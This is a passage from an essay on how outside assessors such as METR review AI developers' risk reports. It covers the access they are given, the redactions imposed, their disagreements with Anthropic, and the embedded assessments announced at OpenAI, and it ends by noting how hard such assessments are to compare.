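Outside assessors can check such decisions only as far as the company allows, and the terms can differ greatly even between two reviews of the same company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions.

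METR had much more access for its study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but it could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. That is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of material they cannot see, much of which METR says could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

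An assessor given access by a developer can still find grounds to disagree with it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that judgement, which is some evidence that an assessor does not have to agree with a developer in return for access.

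Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by mid-October, Anthropic had given METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's protocols include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

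Even with good access, these assessments will be hard to compare, because two companies may run different models, give them different permissions and count different events as incidents. A customer choosing between two agents would still want both to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. A risk assessment could be more useful after that choice, if it covers the permissions the customer plans to grant.
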